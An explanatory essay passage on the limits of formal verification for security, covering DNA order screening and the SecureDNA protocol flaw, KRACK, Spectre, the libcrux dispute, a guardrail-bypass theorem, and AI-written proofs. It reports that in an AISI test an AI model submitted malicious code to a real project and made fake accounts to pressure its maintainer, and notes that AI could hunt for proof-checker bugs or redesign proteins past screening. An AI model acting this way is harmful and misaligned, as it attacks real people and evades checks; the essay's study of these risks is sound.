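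## Can biosecurity controls be formally verified?

For an AI agent to start a pandemic, somebody would have to make the virus, and they may need to buy DNA to do it. Biologists routinely order DNA from companies by submitting the sequence of letters they want. The main biosecurity control that runs on software is the screening of these orders, in which the company compares the sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. Engineers can prove that some of this screening works as intended, but nobody has a specification for the hardest part, which is deciding whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous.

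*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus chemically. DNA then cost more than $10 per base pair, or letter, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024). The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold. Companies in a voluntary consortium screen an estimated 80% of the DNA made worldwide.

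### Comparing two secrets

Baum and colleagues describe SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022. It has to compare orders with a list of hazards, and both should stay secret. A drug company's order may reveal a trade secret, and the list could help an attacker choose a threat or avoid detection.

SecureDNA cuts each DNA order into short overlapping pieces and looks for exact matches with pieces of known hazards and some predicted variants of them. It hides both sets of pieces with a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to repeat but hard to reverse. The hash also depends on a secret key k, which neither the DNA company nor the database holds. If the hash did not depend on a key, someone could hash huge numbers of guesses and see which ones matched, because the pieces are so short.

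Let M(s) be the ordinary hash of a piece s, treated as a number in a system where raising to a power is easy but working out which power somebody used is impractical. Then:

1. The company picks a random number β and sends M(s)^β to a keyserver.
2. The keyserver raises this to the power k and returns M(s)^(βk). It can't recover s, because it doesn't know β.
3. The company cancels β by raising the result to the power 1/β, which leaves M(s)^k.
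4. The company sends M(s)^k to the database, which stores the hazards in the same scrambled form and reports any match.

A keyserver that held all of k could uncover both secrets, so SecureDNA splits the key into shares held by several servers. With five servers, for example, any three could do the calculation together, but any two shares would reveal nothing about k. The servers replace their shares regularly, so an attacker would have to break into three of them between one replacement and the next.

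Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on 67 million base pairs of real orders. It would have refused about 0.4% of the genes, and every refused gene was closely related to a listed hazard. This is good evidence that SecureDNA rarely obstructs honest customers. But the test provides little evidence about how many dangerous orders it would miss, since almost all of these orders were presumably legitimate.

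### What Sherman's team proved

Some of what SecureDNA promises has nothing to do with biology, and engineers can state it exactly. Orders and hazards should stay secret, and each computer should know which other computer it is dealing with. A synthesiser, the machine that makes the DNA, should also obey this rule:

for every order s, if the synthesiser makes s, it has a valid signed screening result that covers s and permits it.

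This is much like the filter that accepts only signed commands for the water pump.

Cryptographers had already proved that SecureDNA's hashing method keeps data secret. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano et al., 2025) provided the first formal analysis of the protocols the system also needs for certificates, logins and messages. The documentation didn't describe these protocols fully, so the researchers had to work them out partly from about 64,000 lines of source code.

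They then modelled the protocols in CPSA, a tool that, like Tamarin, assumes an attacker who controls the network but can't break the encryption. CPSA searches for every essentially different way a protocol can run. If it completes the search and finds no run that violates a security goal, the goal holds for the model.

SecureDNA's login protocol was supposed to let a synthesiser and a server verify each other's identity. Sherman and colleagues proved that it verifies the server's identity to the synthesiser, but found a counterexample showing that it does not always verify the synthesiser's identity to the server. If an attacker controls one keyserver and an honest DNA company connects to it, the attacker can contact a second, honest keyserver, pass its login challenge to the company, and send back the company's signed answer. The honest keyserver then accepts the attacker as the company,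 so the attacker can use the company's allowance of queries to probe the hazard list.

The researchers built a working version of this attack. It resembles one that Gavin Lowe found in 1995 in a well-known protocol that had been public for 17 years.

The company's signature didn't cover the intended server's identity, so the attacker could reuse it with another server. A signed command that leaves out the valve's number has the same problem. In the repaired protocol, each signature also covers both parties' identity tokens and a value specific to that session. Sherman and colleagues proved that both sides could then identify each other. SecureDNA adopted the repair, about five lines of code, in version 1.1.0.

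Sherman and colleagues also found that the database's answers weren't tied to the queries. If a synthesiser reconnected within the same encrypted session, an attacker could swap one answer for another, and the synthesiser might make something it should have refused. SecureDNA doesn't allow such reconnections, so the attack doesn't work at present. Version 1.1.0 has an optional mode in which the database signs its answer together with a hash of the query. This is the kind of evidence the rule for synthesisers requires, but Sherman and colleagues have not analysed this mode.

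They rate the risk from the login flaw as low. An attacker would first have to corrupt a server or trick a company into connecting to a false one, and SecureDNA's monitoring would probably notice the extra queries. SecureDNA's team adds that most of the listed hazards are already public knowledge. The system's cryptography had rigorous proofs, but they didn't cover the login, so the flaw survived.

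The new proofs cover models of the protocols, not the code, and they rely on TLS to protect the connections. They also don't cover the monitoring software, which isn't public and which SecureDNA's team considers its main defence against someone trying to extract the list.

### Nobody can specify "dangerous"

Compare two possible requirements for a screening program:

- for every order s, if s contains a piece on the list, the program flags s;
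- for every order s, if someone could use s to cause serious harm, the program flags s.

Engineers could prove that a program meets the first one. The second is what people want, but it isn't a mathematical statement until somebody defines "could cause serious harm" in terms of the letters in s. Biologists can't do this in general, because the effect of a sequence depends on how the resulting protein folds and what it does inside a living body. The lending contract raised the same problem of defining a fair price, although developers could at least specify a reasonable approximation in that case.

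The rules mostly identify dangerous sequences by the organism they come from. EBRC (2025), an American engineering biology consortium, urged the US government to expand its definition of dangerous sequences within 18 months to reflect the hazard of the sequence itself.

Whether an order is harmful also depends on the customer, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. SecureDNA lets a biosafety officer sign an exemption for such a laboratory. A proof could show that the exemption is genuine, but not that the officer was right to grant it.

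*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a test of how well list-based screening detects unfamiliar sequences. A team led by Microsoft researchers used open-source AI to redesign known dangerous proteins. They submitted more than 75,000 variants to four commercial screening systems (heise online, *Study*), and thousands got through.

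The researchers and the screening companies then wrote patches. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The variants were only computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked as real proteins.

The patches greatly improved detection, but they don't guarantee it. The 97% was measured on one set of test sequences, and the same software might catch a smaller share of sequences from a better design tool. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert called predicting dangerous proteins that don't exist yet a significant future challenge.

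A 3% miss rate would be hopeless for a firewall, because an attacker could keep trying. It is less serious for DNA orders, because each attempt costs money and may draw attention to the customer, and an attacker whose order gets through still has to test in a laboratory whether the protein works.

Another approach is to screen for a watermark, which engineers can define precisely, rather than for danger, which is harder to define. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins without making them work less well. But a watermark shows where a design came from, not whether it is harmful, and it only helps if the design tool adds one.

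### Orders that nobody screens

Even a perfect screening program can only stop orders that are submitted to it. Baum and colleagues concede that no software can prevent the owner of an ordinary synthesiser from opting out of screening.

A water company can protect its customers by hardening its own pumps, but a DNA company that screens its orders gives the public little protection if a dangerous customer can buy from a competitor. Screening therefore depends on competitors doing it too, which is the same weakness that advocates of hardening see in restrictions on AI. It requires rules for companies that sell DNA and the machines that make it, though it might not require limits on AI.

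The US government moved towards such rules on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening services that NIST has tested. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

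Under the previous framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will now also send red teams to test screening services and suppliers. Such testing is probably the best available check on the part of screening that nobody can specify. But NIST's work depends on funding, and Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article on the policy, that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts the money is certain.

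The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Congress is considering bills that would go further. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June supporting mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

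Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, even without a treaty.

Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area, wants more than 80% of DNA and synthesiser companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Reaching both targets would make an attack harder, but almost a fifth of companies could still lack full screening, and an adaptive attacker would look for them.

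Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are harder to control. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* warned that existing rules didn't deal with them adequately. The new US policy requires machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. This is close to the rule for synthesisers given earlier, so a manufacturer could try to prove that its software obeys it. But the proof would have to assume that nobody tampers with the hardware, and an owner with the machine in the building might tamper with it.

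The requirement also applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that many older ones are already in use, and the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back or offer replacements. Gronvall also pointed out that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

A customer might also split an order between suppliers so that none of them sees the whole sequence. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's designers, has warned that the policy doesn't prevent this. SecureDNA looks for short pieces partly to make splitting harder, but this doesn't help if other suppliers use weaker screening or none.

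### From DNA to a virus

Someone who gets hold of dangerous DNA still has to turn it into a working virus, which takes laboratory skill. If AI could supply that skill to beginners, many more people might be able to carry out an attack.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

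Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have reduced the chance of success, left it unchanged, or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

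The trial was inconclusive because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and the results provide little evidence about what an experienced biologist could do with AI.

The trial was easier than a real attack in one way, because the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, so nobody had to get past DNA screening. Even so, 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core tasks, which suggests that laboratory work was itself a substantial barrier for beginners in 2025. But nine participants succeeded, five of them without AI, so it would be unwise to rely on that barrier alone. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but also wants more money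 for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural or deliberate pandemic.

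## Why can software that has been proved correct still be attacked?

A machine-checked proof of security shows that, if all its assumptions hold, no message can take the system outside the states its specification allows. Even if the proof is valid, an attacker can exploit a false assumption or do harm without leaving the allowed states. DARPA's red team managed neither against the seL4 helicopter, but other verified systems have had flaws of both kinds.

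### What the specification left out

The WPA2 security protocol protects a large share of the world's Wi-Fi connections. When a laptop joins a network, the laptop and router exchange four messages and derive a secret key. In 2005 researchers published proof sketches for the core of this handshake and judged it secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without guessing the password.

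Their attack, KRACK, exploits how the protocol handles lost messages. The laptop encrypts each packet with the key k and a counter n, and must never reuse a value of n with the same key.

1. The router sends the third message of the handshake. The laptop installs the key, sets n to 0 and sends a confirmation.
2. An attacker positioned between them blocks the confirmation, while the laptop starts sending encrypted data.
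3. The router assumes that its message got lost and sends it again.
4. The laptop installs the same key again and resets n to 0, so it encrypts new packets with counter values that it has already used.

The key and the counter determine a string of bits, S(k, n). The laptop encrypts a message m by flipping each bit of m where S(k, n) has a 1, which we can write as m ⊕ S(k, n). If it encrypts two messages with the same n, anyone who intercepts both can combine them:

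(m₁ ⊕ S(k, n)) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ S(k, n)) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The secret string cancels out. If the attacker can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a routine request that every laptop sends, they can work out m₂.

The 2005 proofs covered the secrecy of the key and the identities of the two parties, and KRACK violates neither. But they included no requirement about how often a laptop may install a key. Likewise, the specification of the lending contract did not mention a fair price.

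Vanhoef and Piessens argued informally that their proposed repair would work, and the body responsible for the standard adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new versions of the KRACK attack that worked against both repairs. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce KRACK. Most such models assume perfect encryption, but theirs let the attacker exploit a repeated counter. They proved that, in their model, certain later repairs stop the known attacks and a much larger class of similar ones.

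Formal methods did not reveal the attack, but they later helped to fix the protocol. The people who wrote the second model knew what to include because somebody had already broken the protocol. Defenders of a power grid would want to find out what their model omits before an attacker does.

### Unproved code around the proof

A verified program usually relies on some unproved code to read from the network, write to the disk and start the program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16:

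| Where the bug was | Number | Example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between proved and unproved code | 11 | A client could crash the server or insert commands |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification or test case | 2 | The specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Proved protocols | 0 | – |

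One of the interface bugs was in a system called Verdi. Its server treated a line break as the end of a command but didn't check whether a client's request contained one. The researchers requested an item whose name included a line break followed by a second command. The server ran both commands, and afterwards it answered requests for one item with the value of another.

The interface code in a typical system was only a few hundred lines long, so an attacker who knows where the proof stops has little to search. Defenders can concentrate on the same code with a testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues built, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. All three systems were research prototypes, so commercial products might have fewer interface bugs. But the absence of bugs in the proved protocols is impressive, because mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

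A 2011 study of compilers had a similar result. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random C programs and compared what different compilers did with them. They reported more than 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. The errors that made CompCert produce wrong code came from an early stage that had not been proved and from a model of the processor that left out a limit on the size of a number. The developers extended the proof, and tests using about six years of processor time then found no errors of this kind in the new version.

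An AI agent also found flaws in code that the proof did not cover. A researcher removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, a compression program verified in Lean, and gave a Claude agent a weekend to attack it. More than 105 million test runs exposed no memory flaw in the verified code. But the agent found a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and a buffer overflow in the runtime library that compiled Lean programs rely on. The overflow affected every version of Lean.

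The proof checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked in Lean. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. An AI that writes thousands of proofs might find a bug like this by accident, or look for one. Engineers can reduce the risk by running important proofs through a second checker that somebody else wrote, since the two checkers are unlikely to have the same bug.

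### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026 people argued publicly about how much of its software a company may call "verified". Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library with proofs for many of its parts. In February, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software began publishing flaws in it.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, answered that a verified library can still have bugs in its unverified parts. His *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) reports that HACL\*, the older library that Firefox uses, has about 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly, plus 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code. In nine years, the team twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often reported bugs in the connecting code, which is only about 1.3% of the total. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, and invited people to look for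 one.

Symbolic Software (2026) replied with three flaws, two in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM and one in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation listed as complete. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) now lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, because the code mishandled the order in which some processors store bytes. The other four were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a missing step in a calculation.

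Kobeissi's evidence supports Bhargavan's general point, since most of the flaws were outside the proofs, but it counts against Cryspen's management of those proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but Amazon documented more clearly what it had proved and rechecked its proofs automatically. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan later told a reporter that Cryspen "did not do great" with its security advisories.

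Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) raises the count to sixteen vulnerabilities in six projects and extends the criticism to the verification tools, specifically the program that translates Cryspen's Rust code for the proofs. A company that buys a "formally verified" product therefore needs to ask which files and properties the proofs cover, and whether anyone has rerun the proofs on the version it is buying.

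### When the hardware departs from the model

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove how a computer will behave. He said a proof can establish facts about an abstract machine, because people define that machine by rules, but we can learn only by observation whether a physical computer follows those rules. Many computer scientists were furious, but he was right about this, and two later discoveries show why it matters for security.

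Spectre, an attack that researchers announced in January 2018, exploits processors that predict what a program will do next. Suppose a program reads position x of a list only after checking that the list has that position.

1. The attacker supplies valid positions until the processor comes to expect that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker supplies an x beyond the end of the list, where a secret is stored. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads the secret early.
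3. Still guessing, it uses the secret to choose which other piece of memory to load into its cache.
4. It discovers the mistake and discards the results, but the loaded memory stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times several memory reads. The fast one reveals which piece was loaded, and therefore the secret.

A proof of memory safety for this program would be valid on the abstract machine, where no later step runs until the check is complete. Compilers can cause a related problem. Bhargavan warns that they sometimes turn code written to take constant time into code whose timing depends on a secret.

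Rowhammer is worse for infrastructure because it lets an attacker change data. When a program reads the same rows of a memory chip rapidly and repeatedly, electrical interference can flip bits in neighbouring rows. In 2015 Google researchers used this to give an ordinary program full control of a Linux computer. seL4 keeps its capabilities in memory, so on a vulnerable chip a flipped bit might make a capability refer to something else, even if the kernel executed every instruction correctly.

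Fetzer's argument applies to every engineered object, including bridges, so it isn't a reason to prefer unverified software. Observation can also provide very good evidence about a processor that millions of people use, but most of that evidence comes from ordinary use. If one pattern of memory reads in a trillion flips a bit, ordinary use will rarely produce that pattern, but an attacker who finds it can repeat it as often as they like.

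Both attacks are much easier for someone who can run a program on the target machine. In 2018, a Spectre attack that researchers carried out entirely over a network leaked about 15 bits an hour, a rate at which a 256-bit key would take around 17 hours. A pump controller that runs only its owner's software is therefore much less exposed than a cloud server that runs strangers' programs side by side. The pump's owner might also accept a slow leak of data, as long as nobody can change the pump's speed.

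### Correct parts in an unsafe whole

To combine proofs about two components, engineers must prove that the guarantees of one imply the assumptions of the other. Chapar, one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, used an algorithm whose proof assumed a reliable network. But its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that may lose a message or deliver it twice. When the researchers duplicated one message, a client saw the reply to a request but not the request itself.

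Some dangers belong to no single component. Germany once required small solar installations to disconnect from the grid as soon as its frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. In simplified form, the specification for each one was:

if f > 50.2, then output = 0.

Having each installation switch off when the grid's frequency rose slightly was sensible when there were few installations. European grid operators kept about 3 gigawatts in reserve for sudden losses, which is the output of 300,000 installations of 10 kilowatts each. As the number grew, a small rise in frequency could have switched off several times the reserve at once. Proving every installation's software correct would not have helped, because the danger depended on the number of installations, which no installation's specification covered. The authorities had to order changes to hundreds of thousands of installations so that they would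 no longer all switch off together.

WPA2 had a similar problem because several parts of the protocol share the same keys and counters. One of the later KRACK attacks used a feature that lets devices sleep to save power. Cremers and colleagues concluded that there was little hope of analysing such parts separately.

Designers can help by making systems easier to analyse. Cremers and colleagues contrast WPA2 with TLS 1.3, whose design made analysis relatively easy. For a power grid, though, somebody would also have to model the generators, power lines and customers, and keep that model up to date.

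### People, suppliers and configuration

The estimate that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from the call for proposals by Ammann's programme at ARIA. A footnote cites two annual reports, Google's *M-Trends 2025* and Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, but ARIA shows no calculation.

Both reports mainly count intrusions, not money. Google's investigators found that 33% of the intrusions whose starting point they could identify began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. Verizon put the equivalent share of breaches at 20%. It also found that about 60% of breaches involved a human element, which leaves 40% without one. ARIA may have taken its range from the 33% and the 40%, but that is a guess.

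A share of intrusions equals a share of costs only if both kinds of intrusion cost the same on average. Suppose a fraction f of intrusions exploit software flaws, and each costs r times as much as an average intrusion of another kind. Their share of the total cost is:

fr / (fr + 1 − f)

If f is one third, these intrusions account for 20% of the total cost when each costs half as much as the others, and 50% when each costs twice as much. So 30–40% is a plausible rough estimate, but not a measurement to plan around. The shares would also change if good proofs became common, because attackers would shift to other methods.

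Attackers can instead target suppliers. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Somebody had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control.

AI models can attempt this too. In July 2026, during an AISI test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test.

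Proofs could give a maintainer some protection against pressure to accept malicious code. If the project accepts only changes that come with a proof that they meet a fixed specification, the checker will reject code that violates it, however much pressure the maintainer is under. The attacker would then have to persuade the maintainer to weaken the specification, or hide the malicious code somewhere the proofs don't cover. The XZ attacker hid part of the backdoor in files used to build the program, which a proof about the program's source code would not have covered.

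Configuration is harder to protect, because administrators change it often and for good reasons. A verified firewall applies the rules it is given, so if a rule admits everyone, the firewall will let attackers in. Engineers could prove that no permitted setting opens a dangerous connection, but somebody would first have to decide which connections a utility will never need, even in an emergency.

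### Proofs about software and proofs about the world

Andrew Dickson thinks advocates of proof-based plans for AI safety promise far too much. One of his examples is NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal tools to check the design of the system that guided its landing on Mars. But one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk.

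Dickson is even more doubtful about Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA machines that require a proof of safety. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He adds that even with a valid proof, a buyer would struggle to confirm that the machine in front of them was the one the proof described.

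Omohundro replied that he had something simpler in mind. A DNA machine could refuse any sequence that an authority had not signed, and erase its keys if someone tampered with it. Engineers would need to prove only that the machine obeyed this rule, while people decided which sequences were safe. He also pointed out that mechanical engineers build bridges that last for centuries by following precise rules, and that a proof could show whether a design follows them.

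Another participant in the debate objected that the bridge rules work because designers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still build in a weakness. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful AI adversaries, and said this was why engineers need proofs covering every action an adversary might take. But he didn't explain in his reply where they would get a complete enough list of physical actions.

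A programmer in the debate drew a useful distinction between proofs about a system itself and proofs about its effects on other systems. Proving that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions is feasible because both motors are part of the system. Proving that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database is much harder, because the specification would have to describe every database the program might contact. The hardening proposal mostly needs proofs of the first kind, in which a system protects itself. A proof that an AI agent will do no harm anywhere would be of the second kind.

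Adam Chlipala of MIT argues that a system's defenders don't have to list the possible attacks. Suppose a service adds positive numbers, and engineers have proved only that it never outputs zero. If an attacker could inject code and make the service run any program, they could make it output zero, which would contradict the proof. The proof therefore rules out code injection, including by methods nobody has invented yet, even though the engineers never had to mention it.

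This argument is strong against attacks that take over a system completely, as long as its assumptions hold. It is weaker against attacks that achieve less, such as leaking a password encoded as a positive number. Chlipala accepts that specifications can miss problems such as timing leaks. The proof also does not cover an overflow in a runtime library, like the one in Lean.

Dickson's objection about complexity is weak for infrastructure software. A firewall, for example, handles only bits, and engineers can describe every bit pattern it might receive. His objection that proofs are about symbols applies partly, because a proof can guarantee that software keeps a pump's commanded speed within limits, but not that the pipe will hold. His question about whether a machine matches its proof applies fully, though a utility can inspect its own equipment more easily than a customer can inspect a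 chatbot on a distant server. Dickson expects code verification to be worthwhile for the software in power plants and waterworks. His objections are much stronger against proofs that an AI system, a virus or a piece of advice will be safe.

### What undecidability rules out

In 1953 Henry Rice, building on Alan Turing's work, published a theorem showing that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, apart from trivial properties that every program has or none does. People sometimes cite this theorem to argue that verified systems are impossible.

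But engineers don't need to decide this for every program. They need a method that never approves an unsafe program, even if it rejects some safe ones. Suppose a controller contains a loop, and nobody can tell whether the loop always ends. The engineer can add a counter that stops the loop after 1,000 steps and switches the controller to a safe setting. The new program does the same job, and it is easy to prove that its loop ends. Checking a finished proof is also a routine calculation that always ends.

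In June 2026 NIST publicised a theorem that sounds more threatening. It concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that are meant to stop an AI system from answering dangerous requests. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so they can print only finitely many prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so for some prompt x it is true that no program of length n or less prints x.
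2. Suppose a checker could confirm a proof of this for some x. Then a program could search through all prompts and proofs, and print the first x for which the checker accepts a proof.
3. That program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n.
4. So a program shorter than n prints x, which contradicts what the checker confirmed. The checker can therefore never confirm a true statement of this kind.

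Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompt will get past any fixed set of guardrails, but the proof alone doesn't show this. Its unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that can print a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. No prompt could get past a filter that blocked everything, for example, though such a filter would be useless. The conclusion is still sensible in practice, because human language gives attackers endless ways to disguise a request, and Vassilev cites tests in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

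None of this limits proofs about a firewall or a kernel, where engineers can define exactly which messages are acceptable. In its announcement, NIST distinguishes AI systems from traditional deterministic software because AI systems take human language as input. Given the theorem, a utility that let a chatbot run its pumps would do better to treat the chatbot like the hacked dashboard and put a verified filter between it and the controls.

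## Can AI write proofs fast enough to keep up with AI attackers?

Most of the flaws researchers have found in verified systems were in the parts that nobody had proved correct, so the obvious remedy is to prove more. Until recently, that would have taken far more experts than exist. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, the verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. The proofs for the seL4 kernel are about twenty times as long as its C code.

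In a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, AI models wrote millions of lines of proof about widely used software. These proofs cover only a small part of the software that AI can attack, and people still have to decide what the models should prove.

### Guess, check, retry

An engineer gives a model a program and a specification. The model proposes a proof, and the proof checker accepts it or reports which step failed. If a step failed, the model tries again.

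Suppose the task is to prove that the repaired heartbeat routine never reads past the end of b, the bytes that arrived. The model might write a proof based on two conditions, that the routine reads position i only when i ≤ n, and that n ≤ |b|. The checker rejects this proof because the conditions allow i to equal |b|, while the last position in b is |b| − 1. The loop actually stops before i reaches n, so the model changes the first condition to i < n. The checker accepts the new proof, which shows that every position the routine reads is inside b.

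Because the checker catches mistakes, a model can be unreliable and still be useful. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has only a 5% chance of producing a program with a valid proof, sixty independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Sixty programs without proofs might also include a correct one, but the person who asked for them wouldn't know which it was. Kleppmann would even choose AI-written code with a proof over carefully handwritten code without one.

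Attackers also check their work automatically, because an exploit either works or fails. A model can practise on its own copy of the target until it finds an exploit that works. Automatic checking therefore speeds up both sides and doesn't by itself favour defenders.

Models were much weaker at this about a year before the recent results. *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, published in September 2025, tested whether general-purpose models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs), and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so this isn't an exact ranking, but Dafny and Verus leave many routine steps to an automatic solver, while a Lean author usually has to supply more of the proof.

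Even an 82% success rate is low for building a whole system. If a model had an independent 82% chance of proving each function in a ten-function program, it would prove all ten only 14% of the time. *VeruSAGE*, a study from later in 2025, used 849 tasks taken from real verified Rust systems. Its best combination of model and tools completed over 80% of them, though people had already written the programs and specifications.

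### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published a much larger result. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the standard defences against cyberattacks are no longer sufficient, and Claude can now prove security properties of existing software, work that would once have taken experts years.

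They started from fuzz tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by running small programs, each of which feeds input to one part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem turned what each test expects into a theorem about all inputs:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

This was a clever choice of specification because the libraries' developers had already written the tests, so nobody had to invent a new requirement for each library.

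Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 of these test programs, or entry points, in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The theorems are about the compiled programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Rocq's proof checker accepted the proofs.

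The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. It reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At the seL4 team's pace of roughly 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because proofs about individual machine instructions are probably much more repetitive than seL4's, but the difference is still enormous.

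The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them undetected for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A program that crashes on some input can't be proved never to crash, so Claude had to fix such bugs before it could finish the proofs. These fixes may be as useful as the proofs, because anyone who uses the libraries can install them.

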